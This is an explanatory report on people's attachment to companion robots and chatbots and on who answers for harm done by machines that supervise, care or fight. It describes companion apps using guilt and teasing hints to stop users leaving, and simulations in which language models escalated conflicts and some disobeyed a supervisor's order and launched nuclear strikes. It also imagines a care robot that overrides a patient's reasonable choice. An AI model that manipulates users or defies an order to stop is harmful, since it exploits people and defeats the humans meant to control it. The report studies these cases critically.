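Individual practice also cannot replace night staff the care home has dismissed or a hoist it has sold. To find out whether it still has a fallback, the home would have to switch the robots off on a planned night, with extra staff standing by, and time how long the regular shift takes to get everyone safely to bed. If the shift doesn't finish until three in the morning, the home needs more people or equipment before it delegates anything else to the robots.

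## Emotional attachment to companion robots, 1999 to 2026

A care home that loses its lifting robots can go back to hoists and night staff if it has kept them. Someone who has grown fond of a particular robot is harder to help, because another machine may not replace it. Companies have sold robots as companions since 1999, and some owners have remained attached to their robots after the companies went out of business.

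### From a robot dog to talking companions

Sony launched AIBO, a robot dog, in Japan in 1999 at 250,000 yen and sold the first 3,000 in about twenty minutes. AIBO chased a ball, responded to praise and seemed to mature from a puppy into an adult, but it did no housework. In *Hardware Companions?* (2003), Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman studied 6,438 messages from online forums about AIBO. About 60 per cent of the participants wrote as if the dog had a mind of some kind, but only 12 per cent suggested that it deserved respect or had rights.

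Sony stopped making its AIBO robot dogs in 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. Former Sony engineers then repaired the dogs with parts from other AIBOs, and a Buddhist temple held funerals for the ones taken apart. Owners needed spare parts, but the old AIBOs ran on their own software, so Sony could not turn them off remotely. The new model, released in 2018, came with a subscription to Sony's servers.

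Paro is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, with white fur. It moves and squeaks when someone strokes it. Its Japanese inventor, Takanori Shibata, chose a seal because few people have lived with a real one and can compare the robot to it. Care homes use Paro mainly with people who have dementia.

Later companions could hold a conversation. ElliQ, a tabletop device from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, starts conversations with older people who live alone and reminds them to drink water or take a walk. Moxie, released in 2020 by the American company Embodied, was for children aged five to ten. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes Moxie as a 15-inch robot with an animated face that played games, told jokes and used a large language model to chat. The model ran on remote servers that Embodied paid for.

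### What makes people attached

People respond socially to things that seem to react to them. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), a study of social robots by computer scientists and lawyers, cites experiments in which infants followed a robot's gaze and adults attributed intentions to a moving stick. It also cites evidence that people feel more sympathy for a robot in the room than for a character on a screen.

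A daily routine makes a robot's responses part of its owner's life. Jibo, an 11-inch talking robot that swivelled on a fixed base, greeted its owners every day. According to The Verge's *Jibo, the social robot that was supposed to die*, one owner, Kenneth Williams, kept consulting his robot daily for more than a year after hearing that its servers would close. A robot that also remembers what its owner has told it is hard to replace, because a new one of the same model starts without those memories.

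People also become attached to things that seem to need them. Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who spent years observing children and older people with companion robots, argues in *Alone Together* (2011) that people come to love what they look after. She describes a woman in a nursing home, upset about a quarrel with her son, who decided that her Paro was sad too and comforted it.

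People may not notice their attachment to a robot until they are about to lose it. After two years, Christal White of Bedford, Texas, found her Jibo robot increasingly annoying, partly because it interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband were considering moving it to the guest bedroom. Then the robot announced that its servers would shut down. "My heart broke," she said, according to WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*.

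### Effects on older people

The best evidence comes from care homes, where researchers have assigned people to robots at random. For eight weeks, Marian Banks and colleagues (2008) gave 38 residents weekly visits from a living dog, weekly visits from the robot dog AIBO, or no visits. Both kinds of dog reduced loneliness compared with no visits, with no significant difference between them. The residents became attached to AIBO, but loneliness did not fall more among those who were more attached. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having a visit to look forward to.

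In New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 care home residents either to group sessions with the robotic seal Paro twice a week for 12 weeks or to the home's usual activities. Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the control group. The sessions may have helped by getting residents to talk more to one another, a benefit that someone living alone with a Paro might not get.

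In a much larger Australian trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested how much Paro's robotic functions added to the effect of a soft toy. They studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. For ten weeks, residents in some homes had a Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, those in others had a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents with the working robot showed more pleasure and less agitation on video than those who had usual care. Compared with the switched-off robot, the working one held residents' attention better and got them to talk more, but it had no clear advantage in mood or agitation. A soft toy might therefore provide much of the comfort for far less than the several thousand dollars that a Paro costs, though getting a withdrawn person to speak is also valuable.

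The evidence for ElliQ is weaker. New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given the device to hundreds of residents, reported in 2023 that the device had reduced loneliness by 95 per cent. That figure came from users' own reports, and there was no comparison group. People who accept and keep a companion robot are likely to be those who enjoy it, and some would have felt less lonely anyway after the pandemic. The users may well have benefited, but the figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

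### Effects on children

In a randomised experiment with 87 children aged six to nine, Molly Crossman and colleagues (2018) found that a short session with a working Paro improved positive mood but did not reduce anxiety. Brian Scassellati and colleagues (2018) placed a Jibo in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month, with half an hour of social games a day. By the end, the children were better at following an adult's attention, even when the robot was absent. The study had no control group, so practice or extra attention from parents may explain part of the improvement.

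Berzuk and colleagues discuss a smaller study, in which one autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot. He showed fewer autistic behaviours than in class and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher, but the researchers who ran the session warned that a child might form a "permanent attachment" and come to prefer robots to people. One short session with one boy is too little evidence to establish either the benefit or the danger.

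Children are more likely than adults to misunderstand what a robot is. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 play with a humanoid called Robovie, which a hidden operator controlled. An experimenter then put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was afraid. Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend, though the 15-year-olds said so less often. Berzuk and colleagues write that children have told robots secrets they would not tell an adult, perhaps without knowing that the robot may record what they say.

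None of these studies followed children for years, so they cannot show whether a robot friend helps a shy child practise for human friendships or replaces them.

### Experiments on companions without bodies

Researchers can test chatbots on many more people than they can test robots on. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that users have reported friendships, mentorships and romances with chatbots.

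Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of these measures.

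But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This correlation may arise because heavy use makes people lonelier or because lonely people use chatbots more. The trial cannot distinguish the two because it did not assign the amount of use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show whether chatbots are harmless. The randomised comparison showed only that a warm voice or personal topics did not measurably increase dependence over four weeks. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

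*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work by De Freitas and others, which found that conversations with an AI companion can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. The 2025 study examined what happens when the user wants to end the conversation.

The researchers first tested six popular companion apps. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye message, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt, a hint of something interesting to come, or a description of grabbing the user's arm. The rates ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers support with wellbeing and sold no premium extras, never used such a tactic.

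De Freitas and colleagues point out that companies earn more when users stay longer. This makes the pattern suspicious but does not prove that the companies planned it. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular role-play characters, and a character playing a jealous lover may object to a goodbye even if no one instructed it to retain customers.

To test whether the tactics work, they then randomly assigned 1,161 American adults to different farewells after a 15-minute chat with an AI companion named Jessie. Everyone sent Jessie a goodbye and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

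| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A claim to exist only for the user, with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
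| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All the tactics kept people longer than the friendly farewell. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the difference. The hint kept people by making them curious, while other tactics provoked angry replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative farewell. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. In 43 per cent they answered politely, and one person told Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

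Participants were assigned at random, so the tactics caused the delay. But the delay averaged under two minutes, and people had known Jessie for only a quarter of an hour. The plea to stay was the least effective tactic, and about a fifth of the people who answered it pushed back. People may become attached to something that appears to need them only after they have looked after it for a while, as Turkle's account suggests. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers later.

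Nobody in these trials had a robot at home. If people do respond more strongly to a machine in the room, a robot that asks its owner to stay might keep them longer than an app would, just as the pleading Nao delayed a third of the students who had to switch it off.

### Jibo and its four controllers

Attachment makes owners more dependent in Emerson's sense, because they have invested more in the robot and will not readily accept a substitute. This gives power over them to anyone who can alter or withdraw the robot. Four parties held this power over Jibo's owners within six years.

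The first was Jibo, Inc., which took advance orders for about 6,000 robots in 2014, began shipping them in September 2017, and sold its assets to the investment firm SQN Venture Partners in November 2018. In the summer before the sale, after mass layoffs, dozens of former employees returned to the office for a weekend to write the robot's farewell. Xconomy's *Jibo’s Last Dance, and the Social Robot’s Hope for the Afterlife* reports that the robot told its owners the servers would soon close, thanked them for having it around, and danced.

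The order to close the servers turned out not to be final, and the developers withdrew the farewell, but hundreds of robots may already have received it in early 2019. SQN, the second party, kept the servers running but sent no more updates. Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, an owner's account, reports that the servers had begun to malfunction and that the former managers had not spoken to owners for more than six months. Owners themselves could not keep the robots working. One man's granddaughter asked whether they would put Jibo in a box and bury it.

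In 2020 The Verge reported that NTT Disruption, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, had bought Jibo and would keep the existing robots running. NTT Disruption's president, Marc Alba, said the owners' bonds with their robots were one reason for the purchase. The company wanted to place Jibo in children's hospitals and with lonely older people, where such bonds would be useful. The owners' affection thus helped save the robots, but it was also part of what the company was buying. One owner cheerfully described the owners as free testers.

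The rescue lasted about three years. According to Bartneck's *Jibo is dead (again)*, NTT Disruption closed in 2023, and Jibo with it. Before the original company closed, MIT had obtained a licence to use the software for education and research. MIT Media Lab's *Jibo Community Social Robot Research Platform @Scale* (2026) announced a workshop on the robot for July 2026. Jibo therefore survives in research, but most people who bought one for their home depended on servers that no longer run.

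People have also mourned robots other than Jibo. *Death of a Robot* describes a study in which participants read anonymised Twitter reactions to the loss of people, animals, robots and other objects, and guessed what each was about. They thought most of the reactions were about the death of a human. People evidently mourn robots in words similar to those they use for humans, though stock phrases on Twitter are weak evidence of how deep the grief is.

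### Moxie's closure and partial rescue

In December 2024 Embodied told customers that a funding round had failed and that it was closing. Its robot, Moxie, cost 799 dollars, and Latin Times reported that only people who had bought one within the last 30 days would get a refund. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that all Moxies would probably stop working within days, and that parents would have to explain this to their children. Some families also lost practical help, since parents had bought Moxie to help autistic children with social skills.

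After protests from owners, former Embodied technical staff wrote OpenMoxie, a program that lets the robot run from a computer in the home. OSnews reported that the company would also publish the source code. Embodied's servers closed on 30 January 2025.

The rescue reached only some of the robots. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* explains that owners could use OpenMoxie only if they had already installed a particular update. A family that had put its robot away in December and missed the news could find in February that it was too late to restore it. Owners who had the update still had to set up a server themselves, and Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* referred them to a Reddit forum because the company no longer had any customer support.

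Jibo's former staff had considered something similar and rejected it. Rich Sadowsky, the company's former head of security and privacy, told Xconomy that he worried about leaving owners to protect an open system from hackers. That worry is reasonable for a robot with a camera in a child's bedroom. But his caution left Jibo's owners dependent on each new buyer, while a Moxie family with some technical skill no longer needed Embodied.

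A company can also use its power over attached users without shutting anything down. In 2023 the maker of the chatbot Replika removed its ability to hold erotic conversations. Berzuk and colleagues report that users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. In response to users' protests, the company later restored the feature for people whose relationship with their Replika predated the change.

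### Deception and consent

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets soon after AIBO appeared. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), he argues that owners benefit significantly only if they believe, at some level, that the robot cares about them. Since it does not, they have to deceive themselves, which he says violates a duty to see the world as it is. He concludes that manufacturers act wrongly when they encourage the illusion, even if the owner is happy. In 2006 he and Linda Sparrow added that robots in aged care would probably leave older people with less human contact.

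Turkle worries less about false belief than about people coming to accept a performance of care as enough. In her words, "simulated love is never love." A daughter who sees her mother content with a robot seal may visit less often, even though everyone in the family knows the seal is a machine.

Raffaele Rodogno replied to Sparrow in *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016) by comparing robot pets to fiction. People cry over a character in a novel without believing she exists, and nobody accuses them of misperceiving the world. An owner may likewise enjoy treating AIBO as a dog while knowing it is a robot. The forum messages partly support him, since few of those who wrote about AIBO's mind claimed any rights for it. But his defence requires an owner who can tell pretence from reality, so it applies poorly to young children and people with advanced dementia.

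Berzuk and colleagues argue that even healthy adults cannot validly consent just by understanding what they are agreeing to. They must also be able to act on that understanding. Lifelike behaviour triggers responses before people reflect, so someone can know how a robot works and still feel obliged to it. In one experiment they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30 per cent longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background. In another, people disclosed intimate information after the robot had told them "secrets" of its own. The Manitoba participants who renamed files for a robot they thought was broken are another example.

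The polite farewells to Jessie fit this argument, since people who knew they were talking to software still took care not to offend it. But most of them left soon afterwards. The evidence shows that knowing a machine is software does not remove its influence, but it does not show that people cannot resist that influence. They can still choose how to act even when they cannot help what they feel.

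Berzuk and colleagues compare the makers of social robots to bars, which Canadian law requires to look after customers whose judgement they have profited from weakening. The comparison is persuasive where a company profits from the attachment, as a subscription service does. Berzuk and colleagues also note that the parent of an autistic child may feel unable to refuse a contract if the robot seems necessary. It would help such a parent to be told before the purchase who can change the robot, what happens to the child's recordings, and whether the robot will still work if the company fails. An explanation of how the robot works would not help them much.

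### China's rules on humanlike interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules on 10 April 2026 that directly address emotional dependence. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security, they cover services offered to the Chinese public that both simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and maintain an emotional relationship through text, images, audio or video. Ordinary customer service, question-and-answer tools and work assistants are exempt.

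China's regulation on AI companions bars providers from designing a service to induce emotional dependence or replace real relationships. The ban covers users of all ages, and minors receive further protection. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers who do not comply are liable.

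The definition seems to cover a talking robot like Moxie, if a company offered it in China, because Moxie converses by audio and keeps up a relationship. Paro, a robot seal, probably falls outside the definition because it does not simulate a person, although people become attached to it too.

An exit button alone may not achieve much. In the experiment with Jessie, people stayed longer even though a prominent button to end the conversation appeared right after the manipulative reply. The ban on inducing dependence matters more, but it is harder to enforce, because the behaviour that makes a user attached, such as remembering her birthday or asking about her sore knee, is also what she wants from a companion. An inspector could more easily check for particular tactics by sending each app 200 goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and counting the replies that try to stop the user from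 leaving.

An easy way to stop using a companion does not protect someone whose companion disappears, and neither does a ban on inducing dependence. Six Degrees of Robotics argues for standards that cover the end of a robot's life. Moxie's owners would have needed at least software that ran without the company's servers, installed on every robot while the company could still send updates, and instructions that a parent without technical training could follow.

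## Machines as supervisors, carers and soldiers: who decides and who answers, 2004 to 2026

When Embodied closed Moxie's servers, parents knew which company to complain to. It is harder to say who should be held responsible when a machine hurts someone through behaviour it learned but nobody taught it. This matters more when the machine supervises workers, looks after patients or fights, because it may do things to people against their will.

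### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, imagined an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to save its battery. It discovers that galloping uses less power, and while galloping through a flat it runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not tell it to. Matthias argues that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible:

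1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing what it was likely to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual settles who had control. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator answers for the results. If it does not, the manufacturer answers for the defect.
3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules. It learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot eliminate its mistakes without stopping it from learning.
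4. Neither manufacturer nor operator can then predict a particular action well enough to control it.
5. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Machines will therefore cause more and more harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A company selling a robot that learns by trial and error knows the robot will make errors, even if it cannot say which ones. If, to use invented figures, each robot dog had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting a child in a year, a company with 100,000 of them in homes could expect about ten injured children a year. It would not know which children, but it could pad the robot, limit its speed, warn parents or keep it off the market. Similarly, a commander who sends a learning weapon into a town chooses a risk for everyone who lives there.

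Matthias concedes part of this in his notes. He writes that the maker of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, though there may have been no safer lift to sell. He also dismisses statistics, because a high success rate is no guarantee in any single case. But people are responsible for taking risks as well as for harm they foresaw exactly. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and hits a car is responsible for the crash, even though he did not know the car was coming.

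Sometimes, though, the child gets hurt even when the manufacturer has tested the robot properly, the parents have followed the instructions and the risk was worth taking. Matthias compares such cases to a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. The law can still compensate the child by making the manufacturer or owner pay without proof of fault, as many countries do with dangerous animals. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because the family may receive compensation even if nobody is to blame.

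### The 2018 Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

After a real accident, people usually find someone to blame, though it may be the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in automated systems, the nearest human can instead protect the technology by taking the blame for something they barely controlled.

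One of her examples is a test car that Uber was operating in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018 the car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on Vasquez to step in. The company had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up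 about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The car approached at 45 miles an hour, a speed at which it would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 70 metres to stop. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests, and some of the blame was fair.

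But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly, watching a car that drove itself. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultancy, finds this conclusion surprising because the board accepted that people cannot stay vigilant in such a role. The NTSB's chairman, quoted in Insurance Journal (2019), called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

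Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 but declined to charge Uber. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers replied that the show was playing on another phone and that she had been looking at a messaging program Uber used for work. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

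Operators do not always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The technicians could not tell that it was malfunctioning, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before most people heard about the case. Within days of the Uber crash, by contrast, reporters had video of Vasquez looking down.

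Courts can also shift the blame years later. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots reacted wrongly. Elish writes that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for all 228 deaths, citing the known risk of icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that each company must pay the maximum fine of 225,000 euros, less than 1,000 euros per death, and that both intend to appeal.

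### Supervisors

Software can supervise workers without a robot body. In algorithmic management, it assigns work, monitors it or judges the workers. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90 per cent of American managers had at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan.

The employer sets the goal, even if workers deal only with the software. In 2019 The Verge published documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore where software tracked each worker's speed and idle time and generated warnings and dismissals automatically. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the system. Workers could refuse to keep up only if they could afford to lose the job, which depended on what other work they could find.

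Some workers benefit from software management. Alex Wood and colleagues (2019) surveyed 679 people in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who worked remotely through online platforms. Many could largely choose how and when they worked, but the same system of ratings and competition also brought low pay, isolation and exhausting hours. In field experiments with warehouse workers at Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues (2022) compared tasks assigned by an algorithm with tasks assigned by a person. Workers thought the algorithm was fairer and were over 15 per cent more productive under it. This agrees with the earlier finding that people were content to let a robot share out manufacturing jobs, though they may still object when a machine dismisses them.

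An AI agent can also assign work to people directly, without a human manager. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model could ask employees of Andon Labs, a partner company, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money. Although the model did a manager's tasks, it had little of a manager's power. The two companies had set its goal and could have stopped it at any time, and Andon's employees answered to Andon.

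Employers often promise that a human can overrule the software. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined how Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The finding mattered because European data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

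California now has a similar rule for employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements", according to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower one, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone by relying solely on an automated system, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026). If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the result, using the same data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot confirm the result, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

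National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who finds in the file that the employee was on protected leave must set the flag aside. An employer that relied primarily on a machine to dismiss employees must also tell them so, and must describe the data about them if they ask.

The law has several weak points. It does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that the software was only one factor and skip the review. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) puts the civil penalty for a violation at 500 dollars, which is little for a large company. The state's labor commissioner can also seek a worker's reinstatement. Legislators removed protection for gig workers, who are among the people most likely to be managed by software.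 An EU directive on platform work gives them more protection by requiring a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

A humanoid supervisor could also watch workers' faces, but a companion Californian law, AB 1883, restricts this from January 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotions, although the law has a safety exception of unclear scope.

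### Carers

A patient who needs help to get out of bed cannot give up a carer as easily as a worker can resign. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey describe how a care robot could gradually take charge of an old woman. It might first warn her that she has left the cooker on, then turn it off for her, and later restrain her from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. Each step prevents accidents but gives the robot more control over her.

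Medication raises the same conflict. Susan and Michael Anderson wrote a program that reminds patients to take their medicine, and in 2010 they described running it on a Nao robot. A doctor tells the program when a dose is due, how much harm the patient could suffer by missing it and how many hours that harm would take to develop. If the patient refuses, the robot reminds her again later. It notifies the doctor only when the likely harm is serious enough to outweigh her right to decide.

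Here the doctor sets the goal and can overrule the program. The patient can refuse the tablet, as adults able to make their own decisions generally can by law, but she cannot stop the report to the doctor. If she comes to harm, the manufacturer may be liable for a faulty reminder, the doctor for a careless instruction, or the care provider for ignoring an alert. California has tried to keep a professional in charge through AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of licensed staff, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. AB 1979 may not cover a robot that a family rents for the home.

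Having a professional in charge on paper does not ensure that anyone controls the robot. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked what would make control "meaningful", a word that campaigners had introduced in the debate about autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
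- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to steer the machine or approve each action. A person can press every button and still lack meaningful control if they do not understand what the buttons do.

Suppose the eighty-year-old woman who rents a home robot is due to take a diuretic at eight in the morning. The tablet makes her need the toilet often, and she is going to a funeral at nine, so she wants to take it at noon. Her doctor would not object. The robot reminds her every fifteen minutes anyway, and at nine it messages her daughter that she is refusing her medicine. The daughter rings, worried, and the woman swallows the tablet to end the argument.

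Tracking has failed because the woman and her doctor both had reasons to allow the delay, and the robot's behaviour did not depend on those reasons. The doctor could fix this by setting a period within which the woman may postpone the tablet without an alert. The robot would also have to respond to changes in circumstances, for example by alerting someone sooner if she became short of breath.

Tracing has failed too, because the necessary knowledge is divided among three people and none of them has enough of it. The daughter switched on the alerts but does not know that the robot treats "later" as "no". The engineer who wrote the reminder function knows this but does not know about the woman's tablet, and the doctor who prescribed the tablet does not know that she has a robot. If one nurse set the rules, tested them with the woman and had the authority to change them, tracing would be satisfied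 even while the nurse was asleep.

The theory does not settle whose reasons should count when people disagree. If the doctor had insisted on eight o'clock, the robot could not have followed both the doctor and the woman. If she understands the consequences, there is a strong case for following her. If dementia has made her forget that she has already taken the tablet, the robot should not give her another just because she asks.

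### Soldiers

Governments and commanders set a weapon's goals, and the people it is aimed at have no say. The law requires human soldiers to disobey clearly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and some do. A leader who plans a massacre has to worry that soldiers might refuse. An autonomous weapon would remove that obstacle, unless its makers had programmed it to reject such orders.

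Most military AI so far does not look like a soldier. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to carry out an attack. They expect defence contractors to add the most advanced language models to such tools, and they review simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one set, all five models escalated the conflict, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In another, with twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's command and launched nuclear strikes. These were text games, so they are weak evidence of how often a real military system would behave this way. They are still a reason to test whether a system obeys an order to stop before anyone relies on that order as a safeguard.

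It is uncertain who would be liable if an autonomous weapon killed civilians. Commanders answer for unlawful attacks that they order and for crimes by their troops that they should have prevented. A weapon has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime that a commander should have prevented. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be unfair to blame either a programmer who had warned that the weapon was unpredictable or a commander who could not control it, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

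The reply to Matthias is strongest here. If a commander sends a weapon into a village knowing that it cannot reliably tell a fighter from a farmer, that decision is itself wrong. A gap in responsibility remains if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon and everyone who tested and supplied it had been careful. Even then, a state could accept a duty to compensate the victims.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for further talks. The UN Secretary-General has urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The Geneva group works by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. Its mandate runs until the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. At the beginning of October no treaty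 specifically limiting autonomous weapons was in force, although the general laws of war apply to them.

States also disagree about how much control to demand. Many want a treaty that requires meaningful human control, while a 2023 US defence department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion.

Even an agreed rule would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz recall an American-Soviet treaty that banned one of two missiles with identical exteriors. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can establish what an AI system will do. A drone that a person steers and one that selects its own targets may differ only in their software, which the owner could change after the inspectors had left.

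### When human approval becomes a formality

Laws and military policies often rely on a person who must approve what the machine proposes, but that person can easily end up approving proposals without questioning them. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They had little time, and some feared trouble with their superiors.

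Other people who approve machine decisions have spent only seconds on each case. ProPublica (2023) reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this and said the process was meant to speed up routine payments. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied relying on the program in this way and said that analysts examined each target independently.

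People do overrule machines in some settings. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they had other information about the families. In a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, and doctors who routinely dismiss them may also dismiss an important one.

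The rate at which people overrule a machine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine is wrong. Suppose reviewers overrule 1 decision in 100. If the machine is wrong in 1 case in 100, they may be catching every mistake. If it is wrong in 10 cases in 100, they are missing at least nine in ten mistakes. An employer can find out how often the machine is wrong only by having someone judge a sample of cases before seeing its answers.

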